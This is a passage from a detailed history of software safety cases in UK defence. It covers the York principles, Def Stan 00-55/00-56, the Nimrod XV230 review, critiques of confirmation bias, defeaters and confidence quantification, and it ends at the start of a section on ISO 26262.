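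Menon and colleagues sorted deficits into the same classes that British engineers use for risks. An intolerable deficit makes the safety case unacceptable, and a broadly acceptable one needs no more work. A contractor may leave a deficit in between only if the cost of addressing it is disproportionate to the impact of leaving it. They called the result "As Confident As Reasonably Practicable", or ACARP, by analogy with ALARP. The analogy is slightly loose, because ALARP lets a contractor leave a risk only if the cost of reducing it is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. Read literally, ACARP would let a contractor stop gathering evidence somewhat earlier than ALARP would let it stop reducing risk.

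The method is also partly circular, because engineers have to estimate the importance of information they do not have. Menon and colleagues suggested looking at similar projects. If another project had a comparable gap and later found counter-evidence there, the damage to its safety case indicates how serious the gap might be. They thought costs and benefits could in theory be compared numerically, but that a qualitative comparison would often be more useful. The guidance gave contractors and the Ministry a better way to discuss sufficiency, but they still had to use their own judgement to decide it.

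Managers reviewing a safety argument during development could use this information to decide whether to let the work continue, add safety activities, order the team to repeat some steps, or move the project into a "containment" phase for problems that the original plan could not solve. They had to judge the safety argument acceptable before the software could reach formal acceptance. The York group also supplied a catalogue of argument patterns, but warned that no pattern was sufficient on its own, because the same deficit might be harmless in one system and intolerable in another. By contrast, the CAA had given air traffic providers templates and a points score a year earlier.

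### A scale for suppliers

The 2009 guidance suited people who were writing a whole safety case. But dozens of firms may supply software for a large military platform, and many of them wrote it years earlier for another customer. Hawkins and Kelly's *A Framework for Determining the Sufficiency of Software Safety Assurance* reported that suppliers on such projects tended to disagree about what counted as an acceptable approach, provide too little evidence, or misunderstand how their product could contribute to an accident. Some claimed to have developed "safe software" without demonstrating it. The firm assembling the platform then had to do expensive extra work. BAE Systems, a defence contractor with an interest in the problem, funded the research.

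Hawkins and Kelly divided each supplier's task into a risk argument, about how the supplier controls the software's contribution to hazards, and a confidence argument, about why people should believe the risk argument. The risk argument has the same five headings for all software: the requirements are valid, the software satisfies them, they are correctly broken down into more detailed requirements, hazardous failures are dealt with, and development introduced no errors. The confidence argument varies with the software's criticality, which depends on how severe the outcome could be, how much control the software has, and how much backup other equipment provides.

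| Criticality | Confidence that the software meets its safety requirements | Who must be independent | Evidence that the verification tools work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Absolute assurance, with no uncertainty | A separate organisation | Systematic reasoning that they work correctly |
| High | All reasonably practicable steps taken; remaining doubt unlikely to lead to a violation | A separate department | A demonstration that they work correctly |
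| Medium | Remaining doubt matters only in exceptional, defined circumstances | A separate department | A demonstration that they work correctly |
| Low | Remaining doubt could lead to a violation, but not in normal operation | A separate person | Little or none |

This comes close to an integrity level, but the supplier can still choose its development methods. A firm that has followed DO-178B or IEC 61508 can submit its existing evidence, but it must show how that evidence supports each heading and must fill any gaps.

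The top row is hard to take literally. Hawkins and Kelly listed the limits of each kind of evidence: tests may not trigger every output, analysis relies on the accuracy of a model, and reviews are subjective. Three years earlier, in the overview with Menon, they had accepted that nobody can normally demonstrate a software safety claim with absolute certainty. In practice, the row is probably a reason to redesign the platform so that no single program is critical. Hawkins and Kelly also gave no graded criteria for the validity of requirements, although a wrong requirement can invalidate all the work that follows.

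In an earlier paper, *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, Hawkins and Kelly proposed that engineers can determine whether evidence is sufficient only by considering how well it supports specific, explicit claims. On this view, a supplier cannot know whether 3,000 tests are enough until it has stated what the tests should show.

### Four principles plus one

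By 2013 the York researchers had reduced the scheme to a short list. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly, in *The Principles of Software Safety Assurance*, presented principles that they had observed in software safety standards and best practice, and described them as the "immutable core" of any software safety justification. Engineers know them as the "4+1" principles:

1. Software safety requirements address the software's contribution to system hazards.
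2. Engineers preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones.
3. The software satisfies the requirements.
4. Engineers identify and mitigate hazardous behaviour of the software.

The "+1" concerns confidence in the other four. Learn System Safety (2025), a blog by a former student of Kelly's, quotes the original wording: this confidence "shall be commensurate to the contribution of the software to system risk".

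The winch's overload function is small enough to show what each principle adds. The figures are invented. The winch can lift 10 tonnes. If the load exceeds 11 tonnes, the software must cut the motor's power within 300 milliseconds, before the rope can break and whip across the deck.

Under the first principle, engineers have to justify both numbers, which depend on the strength of the rope and on how fast the load rises when the ship rolls. Figures from a calm harbour could be wrong at sea, and even software without faults would then enforce the wrong limit.

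The designers next divide the requirement into steps. The software reads the load sensor every 50 milliseconds, averages the last ten readings to remove noise, and signals a relay when the average passes 11 tonnes. The relay takes another 20 milliseconds to open. Each step has a clear link to the original requirement, but the averaging undermines its intent. If a wave suddenly raises the load from 8 tonnes to 12, the average is only 10.8 tonnes after seven new readings and reaches 11.2 on the eighth. The eighth reading can come 400 milliseconds after the load rises, so the power may stay on for 420 milliseconds.

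A test for the third principle could miss this. When a tester increases the load slowly and steadily, the average lags the true load by 225 milliseconds. Waiting for the next reading adds at most 50 milliseconds and the relay adds 20, so the winch trips within 295 milliseconds and passes. The test has to include sudden loads because they occur at sea.

The fourth principle covers dangerous behaviour missing from the original requirement. If the sensor's cable breaks, for instance, the reading may fall to zero, and the software will treat a heavy load as an empty hook. Engineers could make the software stop the winch whenever the reading is implausible, but they would then have to check that the brake holds the load after an unexpected stop.

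The amount of evidence needed for all this depends on the rest of the winch. If a mechanical clutch slips at 11.5 tonnes regardless of what the software does, a software fault is much less likely to break the rope. Without the clutch, preventing a break depends almost entirely on the software, so the "+1" principle requires correspondingly more confidence.

Most of these ideas had appeared in the CAA's air traffic rules a decade earlier:

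| The CAA's SW01, 2002 | York's Standard of Best Practice, 2009 | The 4+1 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements validity | Requirements validity | Principle 1 |
| Requirements satisfaction | Requirements satisfaction | Principle 3 |
| Requirements traceability | Requirements traceability | Principle 2, in a stronger form |
| Non-interference | No separate heading | Falls under principle 4 |
| Configuration consistency | Part of "software quality" | No direct counterpart |
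| Assurance Evidence Levels | Treatment of assurance deficits | The "+1" principle |

The York group's first three headings have the same names as the CAA's and appear in the same order. Menon and colleagues did not cite SW01, but they listed only three references, so the omission is weak evidence that they did not use it. Either York's guidance drew on the air traffic rules or both drew on a shared source.

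By 2013 the wording had moved further from the CAA's. The winch's designers could have produced a complete record linking the averaging step to the overload requirement without revealing the delay. To preserve intent, someone has to ask whether the detailed requirements still achieve the original purpose.

Standards that share the "+1" principle also measure risk differently. According to Learn System Safety's summary of the York paper, DO-178B emphasises the severity of a failure, IEC 61508 emphasises how much risk reduction the software must provide, and the automotive standard ISO 26262 also considers the driver's ability to control the vehicle. The same program could therefore receive different grades in an aircraft, a factory and a car.

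### The return of 00-55

Even after the York guidance, Graham Jolliffe wrote in *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* that the software guidance people had expected from 00-56 had "proved elusive", despite several attempts to provide the Ministry with suitable material. The obsolete 00-55 was still one of the most downloaded defence standards. The Ministry also wanted clarity and consistency when buying safety-related software, so it decided to reissue 00-55.

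Standard 00-55 returned in 2015 as Interim Issue 3. The Ministry's procurement organisation told its staff of the change in a bulletin, DE&S's *Defence Standards 00-56, 00-55 and 00-27* (2015). The new version covered "programmable elements", a term that includes programmable hardware as well as software. By then 00-56 had reached Issue 6, which kept the goal-based approach. The new 00-55 also used this approach, with five objectives in place of the mathematical proof at the centre of the 1989 draft. Contractors would normally meet these objectives through open standards, and the Ministry gave DO-178, IEC 61508 and the aviation hardware guideline DO-254 as examples.

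The objectives are the York principles with small changes. The fifth, for example, requires confidence "commensurate to the contribution" of the programmable elements to risk. "Commensurate" usually takes "with", which the Ministry of Defence used in 2007, so the "to" is good evidence that the wording came from York. When the Ministry listed the principles again in its 2023 guidance, it attributed them only to "good practice" and did not name the university.

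Issue 4 of 00-56 asked for an argument commensurate with risk. Hawkins and Kelly, at York, cited this when they built their framework, and the Ministry later adopted their general principle in its own standards. Hawkins, Habli and Kelly said they had found the principles across many standards, so 00-56 was probably one source among several.

### The 2023 text

On 14 October 2023 the Ministry of Defence published Issue 8 of Part 1, which contains the requirements, and Issue 6 of Part 2, which contains the guidance. Part 1 still requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". The Ministry said the main change was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall", to avoid commercial ambiguity. However, the Ministry can remove or adapt clauses for each contract, and a bidder can propose alternatives.

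Counter-evidence now appears in the requirements themselves. Clause 9.10.2 states that the contractor "shall undertake systems engineering activities which are capable of detecting counter-evidence". The next clause requires the safety management plan to identify the most effective methods for showing that the system meets its requirements or for providing counter-evidence. The definition now covers any evidence that could refute a specific safety claim, whereas in 2007 the evidence had to undermine an argument that someone had already accepted. According to the notes, counter-evidence that first emerges from an accident in service may indicate that the engineering and safety work was insufficient.

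A test that could fail can detect counter-evidence. The winch test with a steadily rising load would not have detected the delay, so a contractor who relied on it alone would have trouble showing compliance. But the clause is about the system's performance, whereas the 2007 guidance also asked people to challenge the safety case's arguments, which can expose a reasoning error that no test of the winch would reveal. Clause 9.10.2 may also predate 2023, since an earlier issue could have contained it as a "should".

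The requirement for proportionate evidence is now less prominent. The 2023 safety case clauses require objective evidence where practicable, diverse evidence, and sound and trustworthy arguments, but they do not repeat the 2007 rule that evidence must be commensurate with risk. The rule remains in narrower forms. Where the contractor relies on a safety function, such as protective equipment, the requirements for that function must be commensurate with the hazard, and the guidance includes York's principle on confidence.

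The Ministry also recognised that some suppliers cannot write a full safety case because they do not know how people will use their product. Its guidance gives the example of an off-the-shelf winch. The maker can describe the winch's load limits, the danger of trapped hands and how it may stick, and can put these facts in an "Information Set Safety Summary" instead of a safety case. The contractor responsible for a lifeboat system then uses the summary in a safety case for the whole system, and may decide to fit a guard around the winch.

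### Notes on machine learning and autonomy

For machine learning, the Ministry added notes to the existing clauses of Part 1 rather than a separate safety regime. The notes explain how a contractor might meet a clause that does not fit the technology.

Traceability causes the most obvious difficulty. Suppose the missile loader in the earlier example uses a neural network to recognise sailors in its camera images. The contractor can require the network to detect a person in the path of the arm, but cannot point to the lines of code that do so, because training has spread the behaviour across the network's many numerical settings. The Ministry accepts in its notes that direct tracking may be impossible. The contractor must still maintain the intent of the requirement, document its approach in the safety management plan and provide an alternative argument that it has implemented the requirement.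 The duty to maintain intent is York's second principle applied where the usual records are unavailable.

Another note concerns autonomous systems, which may behave unexpectedly because of their design. Someone then has to work out whether the behaviour is a normal part of the design or is unsafe and counts as counter-evidence. For example, the loader might pause before an unusual shadow, which could be reasonable caution or a sign that it cannot reliably distinguish sailors from shadows.

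Machine learning components may produce large amounts of data in service, and incidents may go unnoticed when a system is operated remotely. The Ministry therefore describes automated logging and analysis as vital for monitoring safety. It also accepts that contractors may have to draw on emerging standards from other fields, such as automotive standards for an aircraft, even where these do not fully meet the requirements.

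Part 2 adds a sixth principle to the York list: contractors should address the safety consequences of "adaptive" behaviour. For example, if a winch controller adjusted its own overload limit from experience, its test results could go out of date without anyone deliberately changing the software.

### Civil standards in defence contracts

The Ministry says it uses defence standards only where civil or open standards cannot work effectively in a military context. Part 1 requires a contractor who uses a civil standard to show that it is appropriate, compare it with 00-056 (previously numbered 00-56) and resolve the differences. Part 2 calls the remaining gap in evidence the "Military Delta". A contractor can close it by, for instance, choosing a higher integrity level within the civil standard, testing more thoroughly, arranging further independent review or adding a backup component.

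Separate annexes explain how to adopt IEC 61508 and the American military standard MIL-STD-882E. The Ministry accepts much of IEC 61508's technical process but notes that it has "no explicit requirement for a safety case", so a contractor who follows it must assemble one from the results. If the winch's controller came from a factory supplier with complete IEC 61508 records, the contractor would still need an argument for its use at sea, a hazard log in the Ministry's form, a summary for the commander and access for the Ministry's safety auditor. Similarly, under the annex on MIL-STD-882E, following that standard produces much of the evidence, but the contractor has to add the structured argument.

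Civil standards have therefore changed the defence regime in a way that Issue 3 did not anticipate. In 2023 the Ministry still declined to impose an integrity scheme of its own, but contractors who adopt IEC 61508 also adopt its Safety Integrity Levels. The Ministry accepts a combination of IEC 61508's numerical method and ALARP for choosing these levels, and considers the simpler methods suitable only for simple, well-understood, low-risk systems.

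Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, had favoured this sort of combination. He observed that some people trust compliance with standards even though the standards disagree with each other, while some who build an assurance case ignore the experience that standards contain. In practice, a contractor may do the civil paperwork first and add the argument too late for it to affect the design. The 2023 guidance reduces this risk by asking bidders to identify the gaps before the Ministry awards the contract.

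The Ministry may have published a later issue since 2023. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a procedure on the Ministry's safety management website, took effect in July 2024 and takes its definition of a safety case from 00-056, so the standard was still in use then.

### Defence guidance on AI

In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence issued version 1.1 of Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The directive applies to AI across the department, from office software to weapons, and the Ministry later called it the principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It covers much more than 00-056. AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists ethics, bias, human responsibility and compliance with law, as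 well as safety, security and assurance.

There is no firm evidence that JSP 936 drew on 00-56 or York's machine learning method. The archive's short summary mentions neither, but a summary of that length would leave out most references. An interest in safety and assurance is too common to show that one document drew on another. The second part of JSP 936, a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, was not publicly available, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for an AI ethics tool developed with the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory.

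The link to York is clearer in military aviation. In a regulatory notice, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA, 2024) reported that aviation lacked the specific standards needed to certify safety-critical systems that use AI, because the technology had grown so rapidly. It wanted new standards to be proportionate and consistent with existing assurance, and it tied the assessment of a system's reliability to how serious its failures could be.

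A second notice, from the MAA (2025), lists two sources of help with machine learning in certified aircraft systems: the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's AI roadmap and York's AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for machine learning components. Applicants may consider both but do not have to use either. They must still agree their approach with the Authority through a formal review item.

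## What became of the search for counter-evidence?

A contractor who has to show that a system is safe has a reason to gather evidence of safety and ignore evidence of danger. Even honest people tend to favour information that fits what they already believe, which psychologists call "confirmation bias". An engineer who already believes a brake is good, for example, tends to plan tests that good brakes pass. The Ministry of Defence's 2007 guidance asked people to try to refute safety cases, which should counteract this bias. By then, fourteen people had died after a fire on an aircraft whose safety case contained several false statements about the place where the fire began.

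### The Nimrod safety case

RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006. The crew could not reach the burning part of the lower fuselage, which had no automatic fire suppression (Haddon-Cave, 2017). Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry, and the UK government published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009.

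He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during air-to-air refuelling and met a hot-air duct inside the fuselage. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. If the overflow explanation is right, nothing on the aircraft broke. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* describes both the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it as operating as designed. The danger had built up in stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the duct in about 1969, and British Aerospace added an extra air-conditioning system in about 1979 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Someone had to consider all three together to find the hazard.

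The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces, explains how three organisations missed it. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the safety case and the Ministry's Nimrod project team the third, between 2001 and 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and did not tell its customer how many remained. H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot-air duct, had both labels. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team later classified H73 as "Tolerable".

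So BAE had recorded a doubt about the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft, but the people who approved the work did not follow it up. Other parts of the safety case contradicted facts that crews, maintainers or a visit to the aircraft could have supplied:

| What the safety case stated | What the Military Aviation Authority reports |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
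| Crews used the hot-air duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, was missing in places and was in poor condition in others |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

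If the figure in the last row was for a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would take 30 million flying hours a year, or more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. There were other warnings. Fuel had already escaped from the same valve during refuelling and run back into the fuselage. In November 2004 the air-conditioning duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". But the people preparing the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the job as paperwork.

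The accident counts against the way British defence was then producing safety cases, but it can't show whether Issue 3's demand for an explicit argument would have helped, because Issue 2 was the current version for nearly all of the work. Work on the safety case began in 2001, and military regulations made such cases mandatory in September 2002. The Ministry of Defence issued Issue 3 of 00-56 on 17 December 2004, after BAE had held its handover meetings. An explicit argument might have exposed the reliance on past flights if someone had read it.

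### Haddon-Cave's reforms

Haddon-Cave listed twelve common shortcomings of safety cases. Project teams paid outside consultants to write long, obscure documents about aircraft that the consultants might never have seen. Minor hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, although 00-56 required attention to be proportionate to the risk. Auditors checked the process and neglected the substance. Operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original Nimrod safety case existed, and only one computer terminal, at a BAE site in Chadderton, gave full access to it. He also complained that writers argued that a platform was safe instead of examining why its hazards might make it unsafe.

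He recommended Tim Kelly's January 2008 article "Are Safety Cases Working?" as compulsory reading for people who sell safety cases. The article describes seven traps, two of which bear directly on counter-evidence. In one, a writer draws a neat diagram to claim that engineers have dealt with all identified hazards, and cites the hazard log as proof, although the log is messier than the diagram suggests. In the other, an industry trains people to write safety cases but not to challenge them. Kelly thought the approach could work only if someone was able to dispute the claims and assumptions.

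Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method but change how people used it. He proposed bringing the work in-house and renaming the documents "Risk Cases", which would direct attention to what might go wrong. His six principles were that the cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". He also wanted an independent authority in charge of military airworthiness. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that on 17 December 2009 the Defence Secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs how the government would create one.

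The new Military Aviation Authority's manual still uses the name "Air System Safety Case" instead of the new one, and defines it with the phrase from 00-56, a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case". The Authority also reports that these cases were still too often collections of evidence with nothing connecting them to a claim. It commissioned research, and the resulting report of October 2016 called for safety cases based on how the aircraft is actually used and on an argument, which the Ministry had required from its contractors twelve years earlier.

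Other British bodies used the review as a list of mistakes to look for. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) includes an appendix on the shortcomings and traps from the Nimrod review in its guide for inspectors. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a professional group, devotes a chapter of its *Assurance Case Guidance* to avoiding bias and to cultural changes that might help.

### Objections to the method itself

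Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thought the problem went beyond poor execution. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defined a safety case narrowly, as an argument for why a system is safe. On that definition, the writer starts from the conclusion and selects tests, analyses and service records that support it, so a reviewer judges the system from that selection. A skilled writer can make a wrong conclusion more persuasive, and adding favourable evidence doesn't help if nobody looked for the fatal hazard. Leveson proposed starting with the accident and trying to show how the system could cause it.

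Chris Hobbs took the objection further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015). He wrote that researchers had shown that a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce. If so, asking writers to be more careful will not be enough, and somebody else has to look for the faults.

Safety cases also take time. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe and do little to make it so. It gives Nimrod as an example, and claims that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. That overstates what Haddon-Cave concluded. He thought that a competent safety case would have found the fire risks and prevented the accident. The criticism still has some force, because safety cases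 offer little protection if they work only in healthy organisations, and Haddon-Cave found that the Ministry was under severe financial pressure during work on the Nimrod safety case.

Maibaum, Wassyng and colleagues at McMaster University in Canada approached the matter from the regulator's side. *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases* (2010) contrasts "normal" engineering design, which relies on established methods and standard analyses, with "radical" design, where part of the method is missing because the technology is untried. Civil engineers mostly do normal design. The paper quotes the Canadian concrete code, which requires concrete in thin shells to have a compressive strength of at least 20 megapascals after 28 days and specifies which assumptions an engineer may make in the calculation. An inspector can check compliance objectively, and also learns from years of inspecting similar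 structures what a bad one looks like.

A regulator who receives hundreds of one-off safety cases gets no such education. Each case has its own type of argument and evidence, and no accepted measurement shows whether the argument is sound. Maibaum and colleagues feared that this freedom would discourage software engineers from developing standard methods. They still liked safety cases as a way of organising arguments, and in 2011 the four went on to propose safety cases tailored to each field, with much more prescription about the methods that generate the evidence. They found the usual complaints about prescription unconvincing, because regulators can update their rules and other engineers accept that safety comes before creativity.

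The air traffic experience supports part of this criticism. The CAA eventually supplied templates and a points scheme because providers didn't know what would satisfy it. But the proposed remedy, a detailed software code, depends on a stable field of practice. A code for concrete is based on theory that engineers have confirmed by experiment, whereas Maibaum and colleagues complained that most software standards are based on anecdote. Until better evidence exists, a detailed software code could make reviews more consistent without making the products safer.

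Peter Wilkinson, who regulated offshore oil and gas for Britain's Health and Safety Executive from 1991 to 2001, replied to Leveson in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepted her point about confirmation bias and argued that this bias is why a regulator must challenge the safety case rigorously. He added that prescriptive rules imply the same claim, that anyone who follows them will be safe. Leveson had compared safety cases with the American nuclear submarine programme. Wilkinson thought one navy with a few classes of boat was a poor guide to an industry whose many companies run drilling rigs, fixed platforms and floating production ships.

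They also disagreed over accident rates. Leveson wrote that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that published North Sea data did not support her. But the series he cited begins in the late 1990s, several years after safety cases became compulsory offshore, so it cannot be used to compare accident rates before and after the change.

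Some engineers doubt that the bias is peculiar to safety cases. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor to the System Safety mailing list reported that companies presented the same evidence for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety case assessors. He saw no difference in how the two groups approached it. He did see bias in the international standard IEC 61508, and considered its route for accepting software as "proven in use" weak. This is one person's observation, and an assessor would find it hard to notice a bias that all assessors share.

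*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* accepts the problems that Leveson and Haddon-Cave described and replies that a good safety case also addresses why the system may be unsafe. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins rejected the claim that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but considered confirmation bias a credible risk. Proponents therefore largely accept Leveson's argument about this danger, though whether the search for counter-evidence can be part of the safety case itself remains in dispute.

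### Three ways to doubt a braking claim

Engineers who want an assurance case to include the arguments against it use the word "defeater" for a stated reason to doubt some part of the case. Suppose a manufacturer claims that a fully loaded truck can brake from 60 km/h to a stop within 40 metres on a wet road at any time between services. The evidence is twenty stops on a wet test track, the longest of which took 34 metres. The argument is that these stops represent the ones the truck will make in use.

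| Type of defeater | Example | Effect if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A truck in service took 46 metres to stop under the stated conditions | The claim is false |
| Undercutting | All twenty tests used new brake pads | The measurements may be right, but they do not establish the claim for worn pads |
| Undermining | The speed sensor on the test truck read too high | The measurements themselves are unreliable |

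Each type calls for different work. The rebuttal requires a change to the brakes or to the claim. Tests with worn pads could remove the undercutting doubt. The sensor problem requires a corrected measurement, and the correction may be serious. If the truck was travelling at 55 km/h when the sensor showed 60, its braking distance from a true 60 would have been longer by a factor of about (60/55)², or 1.19. Correcting for this raises the longest stop to 40.5 metres, which is direct evidence against the claim.

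The example also shows how defeaters differ from counter-evidence. The 46-metre stop is counter-evidence because it is a fact that may contradict the claim. The missing tests with worn pads are a defeater but not counter-evidence, since the truck might pass them. A contractor looking for defeaters would have to explain this gap, which a search for counter-evidence alone could miss.

### Where to put the doubt

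In 2011 Richard Hawkins, Tim Kelly and colleagues proposed splitting a safety case into a safety argument and a confidence argument, much as Hawkins and Kelly did for software suppliers. For the truck, the safety argument would contain the braking claim and the test results. The confidence argument would cover the sensor's calibration and the choice of pads, with each reason attached to the step it supports. A reviewer can then see where support is weak without having to untangle claims about brakes from claims about instruments. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra had criticised the CAA's rules for this kind of mixing in 2004.

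A confidence argument can still be one-sided, because its author is again giving reasons to believe. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, reversed the procedure with eliminative argumentation. Engineers list reasons to doubt a claim, the inferences behind it and the evidence. They then try to eliminate these doubts, called defeaters, and confidence grows as they succeed. If the truck's engineers have identified three doubts and eliminated two, they write the result as 2|3.

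The notation 2|3 counts eliminated doubts and is not a probability of two-thirds. If somebody thinks of a fourth doubt, the score becomes 2|4, which looks worse even though the truck is the same and the engineers now understand it better. A manager who rewards high scores would therefore discourage engineers from looking for more doubts. Engineers could also improve the score by listing ten trivial doubts and eliminating them all, so a reviewer has to judge the list as well as the count.

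Version 3 of the Goal Structuring Notation standard, published in 2021, added a "dialectic" extension. It lets an engineer attach a challenge to any part of a diagram, including a link between two parts, and mark the part as defeated if the challenge succeeds. A reviewer is less likely to miss an objection that is on the same page as the claim, but people still have to think of the objections themselves.

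Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 makes the search for counter-evidence part of the method. They compare the record of defeaters to a hazard log. They say engineers should look for doubts systematically and record each one and how they resolved it, so that reviewers don't have to repeat the work. Engineers can also build a "countercase", a complete assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the truck, someone would try to argue, with evidence, that it cannot always stop within 40 metres, which would give them a reason to think of worn brake pads.

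The method also asks whether evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. With invented numbers, suppose the engineers think the braking claim is as likely to be true as false. If it is true, the truck will pass a test with new pads 95% of the time. If it is false, the truck will still pass 90% of the time, because the problem appears mainly with wear. After a pass, the probability that the claim is true is

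0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The test has raised confidence by about one percentage point. Suppose a truck for which the claim is false would pass a second test, with worn pads, only 10% of the time. Passing that test gives a confidence of 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10), or about 0.90. Both results look equally favourable in a report. An engineer has to consider how likely each pass would be if the claim were false to see that the first is almost no evidence for it.

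Some doubts will remain. For example, designers may have good reasons to believe a system needs to tolerate only two simultaneous faults, but a third is always possible. Assurance 2.0 calls these residual doubts, and engineers must assess and record them. A long list of them risks repeating the Nimrod problem, since BAE's "Open" hazards were also recorded doubts.

Of these methods, confidence arguments have the clearest connection with 00-56, because they deal with the assurance deficits described in York's 2009 guidance on Issue 4. Eliminative argumentation draws on philosophy instead. Its defeaters come from work on reasoning that new information can overturn, in which John Pollock distinguished rebutting from undercutting. Its way of counting comes from L. Jonathan Cohen's revival of Francis Bacon's idea that people should test a belief by eliminating the alternatives. Assurance 2.0 also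 uses the philosophical vocabulary of defeaters, but the defence standards probably had some influence on it, because one of its developers, Bloomfield, belonged to the firm that worked on the software part of Issue 3.

### Putting a number on confidence

*How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) collects published criticisms of assurance cases, including that they deal poorly with confidence and uncertainty. A single figure for confidence would let a regulator set a threshold and reject any case below it. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate such a figure, often by assigning a probability to each piece of evidence and combining these into a probability for the main claim.

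Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA examined twelve such proposals in work published in 2016 and 2017. Five used Bayesian networks, which represent how the probability of one statement depends on others. Five used Dempster–Shafer theory or a similar approach, which keeps ignorance separate from disbelief, and two used other techniques. The proposers had usually supported their method with a worked example that gave a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway altered those examples and found that every method could produce an implausible one. They concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone relied on them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

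A formula that simply averages the confidence in twenty pieces of evidence would give 95% if nineteen scored 100% and one scored zero. If the missing piece is the test with worn pads, a reviewer needs to know that, and the figure doesn't show it. A more elaborate formula might avoid this error but introduce another that is harder to detect.

The NASA study showed that the methods can fail, not that they usually do. It also does not rule out calculations with a more modest purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby apply probabilities only after engineers have judged the logic of the case to be sound. They see them as useful mainly for weighing residual doubts and deciding how much effort to put into less critical systems. Under that rule, nobody would calculate the 95% average, because the case would already have failed over the missing test.

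### Do safety cases make systems safer?

For any safety activity, we should ask whether it works and whether it is worth the cost. Habli and colleagues pointed out that nobody has answered these questions for most safety activities, and that there is very little research on them for safety cases. In 2012, Rae and McDermid reached no firm conclusion about the goal-based standards that call for safety cases.

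Accident statistics are unlikely to settle whether safety cases work. Suppose an industry has one disaster every twenty years on average, a rate of 0.05 a year, and then adopts safety cases. The 3/T formula for failure-free testing implies that the industry would need 60 years without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was now below the old one. Technology, staff and other rules would all change in that time. Wilkinson made the same point, that disasters are rare and it is hard to separate the effect of a safety case from everything else that affects them. Figures for minor injuries do not help, because they correlate poorly with the risk of a major accident.

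The best study Wilkinson could offer was an August 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of Britain's offshore rules. It found good support for the view that safety cases improved the identification and control of hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations in such a structured way before writing one. Opinions on safety culture were mixed but positive overall, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the expense. These findings concern what people in the industry believed. They make it plausible that preparing a safety case is useful, but they do not show that the finished argument is sound or that it prevented an accident.

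The dispute over bias may be easier to test. A message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* restates Leveson's objection as the claim that people are more likely to conclude wrongly that a system is safe under a safety case regime than under one where they tick off specific protective measures. The writer added that the opposite mistake is also common, since a system may be safe even when the argument for it is badly flawed. Researchers could give reviewers systems with known faults, vary the form of the safety documents, and count both kinds of error. They could also compare documents with and without recorded defeaters to see whether the newer methods help reviewers find faults or only make the documents longer.

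## What did automotive functional safety take, and what did it reject?

Before the international standard ISO 26262 came out in November 2011, car makers had no formal duty to write a safety case. Palin, Ward and colleagues (2011) explained in *ISO 26262 safety cases* that the case for a vehicle was implicit and consisted of compliance with extensive national and international regulations and standards. Like Defence Standard 00-56, ISO 26262 requires an explicit safety case, though only from companies that claim to follow it and only for a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. But it kept integrity levels and tables of recommended methods, and it left out ALARP and any counterpart to the Ministry of Defence's guidance on trying to refute a safety case.

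### The inheritance from IEC 61508

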